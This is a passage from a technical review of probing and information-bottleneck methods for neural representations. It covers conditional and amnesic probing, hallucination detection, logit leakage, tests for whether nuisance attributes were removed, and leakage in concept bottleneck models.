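Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, build on this definition and reject the first premise of the argument from invertibility. In their view, estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. A function that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number preserves all the mutual information, but almost no reader can use that number.

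Their method measures what a representation adds to a baseline B, such as the word's own context-free vector. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation together, train another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, and subtract the second score from the first. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference estimates

I_V(H→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,H).

Ordinary comparisons train one probe on B and another on H, which penalises H for lacking information that B already supplies. Conditional probing removes that penalty, and the second stage of the speech bottleneck uses the same idea.

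The choice of measure affects even a simple comparison, such as which of ELMo's two upper layers better represents part of speech.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of the same probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Description length, probe included | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | 1 |
| Usable information, compared with layer 0 | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
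| Usable information beyond layer 0 | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | 1, narrowly |

The last two rows come from a different corpus, but this doesn't explain why the measures disagree. Hewitt and Liang suspected that layer 1 had higher accuracy because probes can identify the word itself more easily from it. The conditional result largely supports them, because the gap between the layers nearly disappears once the probe receives the word's own vector. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, Hewitt and colleagues also found that the part-of-speech information missing from the input layer stays usable much deeper into the network than ordinary probes had suggested.

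### What a bottleneck limits

The other methods constrain the probe or choose what to compare it with. A linear probe restricts the kind of function, a narrow hidden layer restricts its size, and description length penalises complicated weights or slow learning. A VIB instead limits how much information, in nats, the probe can take from each hidden state. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities, because a researcher can manipulate either figure when it is reported alone. Varying β in a VIB gives a similar curve, with retained information instead of probe complexity on the horizontal axis.

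The prediction term of the VIB fits into this framework. Once training has found the best decoder in its family, H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is the usable information in the code Z for that family, as long as the family includes a decoder that ignores the code and outputs the overall label frequencies. The VIB objective therefore favors a code that is useful to that family of decoders and contains little else.

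The limit on nats doesn't restrict how difficult the encoder's computation can be. In the agreement example, a nonlinear encoder can multiply the two coordinates and pass on the resulting bit. The rate is low, even though a linear probe on the hidden state would find nothing. Similarly, an encoder able to decrypt a message could pass on just its topic.

The limit does not prevent memorisation either. Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags from the same distribution as the real ones, so an ideal code uses about the same number of nats for either. A bottleneck could look up each word's random tag and pass on only the tag. To show that pretraining made a property easy to read, a VIB study would need a comparison with random tags or an untrained model, just as a probing study does. Li and Eisner's comparison with ELMo's layer 0 partly serves this purpose.

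A bottleneck can therefore show that information is readable by its own encoder and decoder. If the result holds on new data, the information is also present in at least the measured amount. The objection that every representation contains everything does not undermine this conclusion, because the noisy code Z is not an invertible copy of the sentence, and what it keeps has to be measured. But what Z keeps depends on the labels and β used to train the bottleneck, as well as on the model.

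In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the influence of labels. They trained a network to compress blocks of hidden states into discrete codes and reconstruct the states from them. They then estimated the mutual information between codes by counting how often pairs occurred together. This avoids training a probe for each property. The results suggest that language models retain information about correct continuations that they don't produce. However, the compressor still determines which differences between states the codes preserve, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only relative values of mutual information. Like a VIB, their method doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

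### Readable but not needed

A model's hidden state can hold information that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help a network with the task. They trained one network on these pairs and another on the same number of unrestricted pairs, then froze both and probed them for tense on other sentences.

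For a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probe predicted tense with 82.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8% after training in which tense was constant, compared with 50% for guessing. The same experiment gave 79.5% and 78.8% for the grammatical number of the subject, and 76.1% and 75.5% for that of the object. The words that signalled each property in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set, so the probe could not have memorised them.

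Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Training on a task evidently does not remove all the information the task doesn't need, since accuracy was still above chance and, in a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded a property that occurred only as random noise.

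The experiment shows only that the network did not need tense to learn the task. A network trained only on past-tense sentences could still respond to tense if given sentences in the present. To find out whether a trained model uses a property, researchers have to change the property inside the model and see whether the output changes.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes such a test for BERT. The test erases a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden state, passes the altered state to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. The properties that a probe could read well were not necessarily the ones BERT relied on to predict words.

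If the predictions change, the erasure may have damaged something else that shares the same directions, so a fair test compares the result with removing an equal amount of unrelated information. If they don't change, the erasure may have been incomplete. A common technique deletes the direction a linear classifier uses, but in the agreement example a linear classifier finds no such direction in the first two coordinates, so the information would survive. A model may also hold a second copy of the property in another direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction "is not a necessity test", and its main title names the obvious check, training a new probe after the deletion.

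### Detecting and suppressing hallucinations

*VIB-Probe*, the bottleneck on attention heads mentioned earlier, also intervenes on the model. It targets hallucination, which here means mentioning something that isn't in the image. The encoder receives the output of every head in every layer as the model produces a word (1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5, one of the four models tested). It compresses this into a 256-dimensional code, which a linear decoder turns into a risk score. The weight β rises during training to at most 0.0003.

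The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over the four models. POPE and AMBER consist of questions with short answers, and the other two tests use longer descriptions. The plain probe uses only the last layer's hidden state, and DHCP is an existing detector based on patterns of attention between words and image.

| Test | Plain probe | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 93.9 | 95.1 | 95.9 |
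| AMBER | 74.9 | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| M-HalDetect | 78.4 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| COCO-Caption | 71.8 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

The detector may beat the plain probe because it reads more of the model, rather than because it compresses what it reads. A fairer comparison keeps the network and removes the KL term. Removing it lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) from 82.4% to 71.9% for LLaVA-1.5 on M-HalDetect. For Qwen2.5-VL, the area fell from 80.8% to 67.3% on M-HalDetect and from 96.4% to 92.1% on POPE. The KL penalty seems to help the detector on new examples.

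These results show that signs of hallucination are present in the attention heads and readable by this detector. The second step tries to act on them. When the risk score exceeds a threshold, the method computes the gradient g of the score with respect to each head's output o and selects the 5% of heads with the largest |g·o|. It multiplies each selected output by

1 − 0.001 × max(0, g·o),

and the model then chooses the word again. The change is slight unless the product is large, since a head with g·o = 10 keeps 99% of its output.

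Across 500 photographs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 59.3% to 44.9%. The share of all mentioned objects that were absent also fell, from 18.2% to 14.1%, which suggests that shorter captions alone don't explain the drop. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE rose from 82.6% to 83.7%, slightly below the 84.0% of an existing method that strengthens attention to the image. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose from 84.1% to 88.2%, the best result of the methods compared.

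The intervention changes the model's own computation, so it provides better evidence about causes than any probe score. If the improvement is reliable, the whole procedure reduces hallucinations. *VIB-Probe* also attributes "strong causal influence" to the selected heads, but the experiment does not establish this. The gradient comes from the detector and shows which heads affect its risk score. A head could affect that score because it responds to an error that arose elsewhere in the model.

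The paper reports no comparison with suppressing equally many random heads by the same amount at the same moments, so it does not show whether the choice of heads matters. Any small disturbance at a risky moment might make the model choose a safer word. Even if suppressing the selected heads worked better than suppressing random ones, this would show only that their outputs matter, because the method scales down everything a head transmits. To test whether the model uses the particular information in the code, one would have to change that information and leave the rest of each head's output alone.

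### Details nobody asked about

In *What do your logits know?*, Apple researchers Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much unrequested information survives up to a model's output. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. The controlled part used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, along with copies that had added noise or blur.

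Before a model answers, it computes a score, or logit, for every word or word piece in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability of each. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states from each layer, on the scores for "yes" and "no" alone, and on larger sets of high scores. They also simulated an outside user who can see only the top 20 scores, as many commercial services allow. They kept all versions of an image together in either the training data or the test data.

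The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three rows are accuracies, averaged equally over the classes. The last row is the average counting error, so lower is better.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best hidden layer | "Yes" and "no" | 30–40 scores | 15 times as many | The same, with only 20 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
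| Size of that object | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Its position on a 3 × 3 grid | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Number of other objects | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 | 1.55 |

The colour results partly reflect the question, because most questions included an adjective, as in "yellow sphere". Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated attributes mentioned in the question from the rest. Probes predicted the mentioned attributes better, but they also predicted the others with high accuracy from a few dozen scores or fewer. Position and the number of other objects never appeared in a question, so its wording can't explain those results.

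Results on photographs were similar. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's hidden state could tell with 94% accuracy whether the photograph contained a person. The scores for "yes" and "no" gave 50%, which is chance. Several hundred scores gave 92%, but only 58% when just 20 were visible for each answer. An outside user would therefore learn something, but much less than someone with all the scores. In the simulation with 20 visible scores, 100 queries were enough to train a probe that beat guessing on the generated scenes, and the benefit of more queries levelled off at around 5,000.

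The scores for "yes" and "no" held little information even about image quality, although enough noise tended to switch the models' answers from "yes" to "no". On the generated scenes, predicting the noise level from Qwen's two scores gave a squared error of 0.78, compared with 1.00 for guessing and 0.01 for the hidden state. Fedzechkina and colleagues nevertheless write that the two scores predict the noise level with high accuracy.

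They also point out that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model causally uses it. For a one-word answer, the model picks the word with the highest score, and the two scores that normally determine the answer contain very little information about the other objects. The number of those objects is present in the hidden state and partly readable from it, but it seems to have little influence on the answer. That is not necessarily a defect, because a general-purpose model can be asked anything next, and the same image might need a caption. A bottleneck trained on these yes-or-no answers would need to keep at most one bit, so training would favor dropping the object count.

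## How to tell whether the nuisance is gone

Claims that a bottleneck has removed a nuisance rest on a low rate or on a probe that fails to recover it. Both concern leakage, the information in a code that its designers meant to exclude. Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues (2022), in *Bottlenecks CLUB*, define leakage through an ideal adversary who wants to infer a sensitive attribute S and loses −ln q by assigning probability q to its true value. Seeing the code lowers the adversary's average loss by exactly I(Z;S). No real probe can do better, so

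H(S) − (the probe's cross-entropy on new data) ≤ I(Z;S) ≤ rate.

If a probe can predict the nuisance attribute from the representation, this gives a lower bound on how much information about the attribute remains. A failed probe leaves that bound at zero, which was already known before the test, so only a small upper bound can prove that the attribute is gone.

### How much the rate guarantees

A very low rate strongly limits what a code can reveal about the nuisance. If a code carries 0.01 bits, nobody can use it to guess a balanced yes-or-no attribute with more than 56% accuracy. At 0.1 bits the limit is 68%, and at 1 bit perfect accuracy is possible.

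Rates in practice are much higher. The best MNIST codes of Alemi and colleagues had rates of 10 to 100 bits. Identifying the digit takes at most 3.32 bits, which leaves room for about 7 to 97 bits about other things. Seven bits are enough to identify one writer out of 100, and 16 are enough to identify any of the 60,000 training images. The codes may contain far less than that about handwriting, but we can't tell from the bound.

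Li and Eisner's word codes carried about 50 nats each, while part of speech has an entropy of 2.1 to 2.5 nats in their nine languages. Their bottleneck had to predict parses, which takes more information than part of speech. But with at most 30 possible heads for each word and roughly 40 relation labels, a parse needs no more than about 7 nats per word. The remaining 43 nats would be more than enough to identify any one of the 254,000 words in the English data, which takes 12.4 nats.

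If each code for a speech clip carries 0.05 bits more than transcription requires, a four-second clip at 50 codes a second carries 10 extra bits. Identifying one of 24 speakers takes only 4.58 bits.

The rate can also be high because r(z) fits the distribution of codes badly, for example when coordinates are redundant. If two coordinates encode the same feature, each with independent noise that makes up a tenth of its variance, the rate under a standard normal r is 3.32 bits, because this r assumes the coordinates are independent. Together they carry only 2.12 bits, since the second mostly repeats the first.

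A better r lowers the upper bound on mutual information, but it is hard to tell how much of a high rate is actual mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no high-confidence lower bound estimated from N samples can exceed the order of ln N. Confirming 50 nats this way would take roughly e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, samples.

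### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe may fail because the encoder has learned to defeat that particular probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and used an adversary with gradient reversal to discourage it from encoding the author's race. They balanced the data so that guessing would be 50% accurate. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which looks like complete removal. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that the adversarial training had not used. This is probably because the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained but was fixed while the new classifier trained.

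Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested codes trained with the conditional VIB loss, which penalises both total information and information about a named attribute. A network with two hidden layers tried to infer the attribute from the code. They then made the attribute easier to read in three steps:

1. Train a separate network to predict the attribute directly from the input.
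2. Train a converter that turns each compressed code into the vector that the separate network computes for the same input.
3. Predict the attribute from the converted code.

The table gives the accuracy of inferring the attribute, in per cent.

| Label | Attribute | Guessing | Ordinary network | With penalties | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's mortality risk | Age group | 16.00 | 32.52 | 26.60 | 27.05 |
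| Gender of a face | Race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.30 | 54.31 |
| Gender of a face | Identity | 1.42 | 33.65 | 10.61 | 16.40 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 2.29 | 3.10 |

The penalties reduced leakage in all four cases and lowered label accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. By the data processing inequality, conversion cannot add information about the attribute, so the rise from 10.61% to 16.40% for identity means that the first probe missed information that was already in the code.

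The last two rows need a higher baseline than blind guessing, because the label narrows down the attribute. A person's identity determines the gender label, and the type of scene determines whether it is indoors, although Song and Shmatikov describe the attributes as uncorrelated with the labels. Someone who knew only the label could guess the most common person or scene type in that class and be right up to twice as often as a blind guesser. That raises the baseline for identity to as much as 2.8%, so the face codes clearly leak. For scenes the baseline could be as high as 2.7%, so the label alone could explain the 2.29%, and only the converted score of 3.10% suggests that the codes reveal more than the label does.

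Weak probes make removal look better than it is. Song and Shmatikov inferred attributes from adversarially trained codes much more accurately than earlier work had. They point out that the earlier work used logistic regression, which was weaker than the adversary used in training. They also found that a model can leak an attribute that could not have been penalised in training. Gender classifiers trained without any penalty on faces of a single race still revealed the race of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy.

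### Stronger tests

A failed probe is informative only if it would probably have detected a leak. It should therefore be nonlinear, at least as powerful as any adversary used in training, and able to take the whole sequence of codes as input. Researchers should train it from several random starting points and on increasing amounts of data, to see whether its score is still rising. A useful control is to mix a small, known amount of the nuisance attribute into the code and check that the probe detects it. Detecting the attribute in the uncompressed hidden state is an easier test, because the signal may be stronger there than in the code.

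The score also needs a confidence interval. Across eight speech models, Mohebbi and colleagues' probes predicted gender from the text code with 51% to 56% accuracy, which they describe as random. On 1,000 clips divided equally between men and women, random guessing would score between 46.9% and 53.1% in 95% of trials. The probes scored 55% or 56% on three of the eight models, so those models' text codes probably contain a little information about gender. But the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because the clips come from only 24 speakers and are not independent.

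A score inside the interval doesn't show that the nuisance is gone either. If a probe's true accuracy were 52%, a standard significance test on 1,000 clips would miss the difference from chance about three times in four. A 0.8 chance of detecting it (the test's statistical power) would require about 4,900 clips. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recommends a power of at least 0.8, estimated over several random seeds, when comparing two probes.

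Zhu and colleagues also calculate that a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers comes within 5 percentage points of the best possible accuracy after 40,000 training examples. They count 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, but 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With the correct count, the bound at 40,000 examples is over 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. Their advice on statistical power does not depend on this calculation, and the amounts of data they recommend gave a power above 0.8 in their experiments.

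For some codes it is possible to bound what every conceivable probe could do. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, use a decision tree that sorts inputs into a small number of cells, and the code is simply the cell. Suppose there are three cells, which receive 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 40%, 30% and 30% of another. The best possible reader guesses, in each cell, the group more likely to land there. Its accuracy, averaged equally over the groups, is

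½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 55%.

Jovanović and colleagues estimate the groups' shares in each cell from a finite sample and put confidence limits on them to get a ceiling that holds with high probability for any classifier. The method depends on counting, so it doesn't work for a continuous code from a neural network. It could be adapted to a single discrete tag from Li and Eisner's set of 64, as long as the classifier sees only the drawn tag and not the probabilities it was drawn from. It could not cover a whole sentence, because a 20-word sentence has about 10³⁶ possible tag sequences.

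### The noisy code and its mean

The rate limits what the noisy code reveals, but many systems switch the noise off after training and use the mean instead. Suppose s is a standard normal nuisance and one dimension of the code is

z = as + σε,

with a and σ equal. The signal and the noise are equally strong, so z carries half a bit about s. The mean is as, and dividing it by a gives s exactly. A guarantee of half a bit for the noisy code is therefore no guarantee at all for the mean.

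The gap is widest when compression looks most successful. If a is 0.01 and σ is almost 1, the noisy code carries about 0.00007 bits about s, so even 128 such dimensions for 128 different nuisances would have a total rate below 0.01 bits. Yet a probe could still recover every nuisance exactly from the means. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to a standard spread before fitting a probe, which undoes the shrinkage. When the noise is weak, the sample and the mean are nearly the same, so it matters little which one is probed.

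Repeated sampling gradually cancels the noise. With a and σ equal, three independent draws for the same input together carry 1 bit about s, and 12 draws carry 1.85 bits. Alemi and colleagues report results from a single draw and from averaging the decoder's predictions over 12 draws. A service that returned a fresh noisy code each time someone submitted the same recording would leak more about s with every request.

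Mohebbi and colleagues use the mean after training, so a low rate would not guarantee that their text code is free of speaker information. Their probes also take the mean as input, so they test the code that an application would receive.

Li and Eisner's parser reads one noisy sample for each word, while their classifier, which predicts word stems, reads the mean. This makes their evidence of removal conservative, since a sample cannot contain more information about the stem than the mean and standard deviation from which the encoder draws it. However, some stems that the classifier can still predict from the mean may not be predictable from the noisy samples the parser used.

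The standard deviation can also leak nuisance information. If the mean is always 0 but σ is larger for women's voices than for men's, a probe on the mean finds nothing, even though values of z far from 0 are more likely to come from a woman's voice. A thorough test therefore gives the probe both the mean and the standard deviation. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) trained classifiers on samples, means, and means joined with standard deviations, and accuracy differed by at most 1.5%. But those codes came from variational autoencoders, which have to keep enough detail to rebuild an image. The differences could be much larger in a heavily compressed code.

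The probes should use the same version of the representation that the finished system passes on, either the mean or a noisy sample. If the system passes on the mean, the rate does not limit how much nuisance information remains. A system that relies on the rate must keep the noise, and it should draw the noise once per input and store the result so that nobody can average the noise away over repeated draws.

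### When a unit should hold one concept

Leakage is also a problem for concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the label from those concepts. These models are meant to make decisions that people can follow and correct, but the predicted values can encode more than the probability that a concept is present (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage of information about other concepts from task leakage, where a unit is more informative about the label than its true concept is.

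Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective allows nuisance information to remain because it rewards each unit Zⱼ for predicting its concept Cⱼ but does not penalise anything else the unit contains. For example, a unit meant to show whether an object is red could output 2.1 for a red object on the left and 2.6 for one on the right. A sigmoid converts these to probabilities of 0.89 and 0.93, so both outputs correctly indicate "red", but the next layer can still read the object's position from the difference.

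Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ),

the information the unit carries about the input beyond its concept. An ordinary VIB penalises the concept as well, because I(Zⱼ;X) = I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ). Here only the second part adds to the loss, so a unit can in principle bring the penalty to zero without losing its concept. The bound on the penalty is then a direct ceiling on leakage, without the label's share that makes an ordinary rate hard to interpret.

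To compute it, Almudévar and colleagues replace the single reference distribution r(z) with one for each value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the references are Gaussians with means 3 and −3 and standard deviation 1. The encoder's noise also has standard deviation 1, so the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the unit's mean and the reference's mean. A unit with mean 3.5 for a red object adds 0.125 nats. The full loss, with β again as the weight on compression, is

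L = task loss + α Σ concept loss + β Σ KL(p(zⱼ|x)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ)).

To measure leakage, they withheld some features that help to determine the label. As in conditional probing, they compared how well classifiers predict a withheld feature from the true concepts alone and from the true concepts plus the code. The difference in cross-entropy, divided by the feature's entropy, is the share of uncertainty about the feature that the code removes. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties. CIFAR-10 contains everyday photographs, CUB contains photographs of birds, and AwA2 contains photographs of other animals. All figures are percentages.

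| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage, ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Leakage, concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Leakage, weak penalty | 10.7 | 2.5 | 18.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Leakage, strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Task accuracy, concept bottleneck | 99.9 | 100.0 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 91.1 |
| Task accuracy, weak penalty | 92.7 | 100.0 | 72.4 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
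| Task accuracy, strong penalty | 24.9 | 30.1 | 70.5 | 73.5 | 88.7 |

Ordinary concept bottlenecks leaked almost as much as networks without concepts on every dataset except Shapes3D. Concept embedding models, a variant that gives each concept a richer representation, leaked even more on MPI3D, at 43.2%. On the two sets of simple images, the strong penalty removed all the leakage the classifiers could detect. Concept accuracy stayed at 100% on those two sets and fell by at most half a percentage point on the others.

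The large drop in task accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D is expected if removal succeeded, because the label is the object's shape and the concepts alone contain little information about it. A feature unrelated to the label can be removed without such a drop. Leakage for vertical position in MPI3D was 7.4% in the ordinary concept bottleneck, and leakage for orientation in Shapes3D was 20.6%. Both were 0.0% at all three penalty strengths.

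The method reduced leakage much less on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and the reductions on CUB and AwA2 are about as large as the reported variation. Almudévar and colleagues conclude that their models effectively eliminate nuisance information, but acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on highly varied data.

Leakage also affects corrections that a person makes by overwriting a concept's unit, because the edit changes any other information in the unit. In ordinary concept bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes increased label error. The minimal models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections, except on AwA2, where all the models leaked little and performed alike.

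The Shapes3D results also contain a leak that the measurement misses. With the weak penalty, the code removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld features (floor and wall colour), but the model still identified the shape every time. With the strong penalty, the model identified the shape 30.1% of the time. If 30.1% is the highest accuracy possible from the concepts alone, the weakly penalised code must contain at least 1.7 bits of information about the shape beyond what the concepts provide.

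In this dataset, the concepts and the two colours together determine the shape. A code can therefore contain the shape while revealing little about either colour separately, and the classifiers tested each colour on its own. Comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts would have exposed the leak without any probe for colour.
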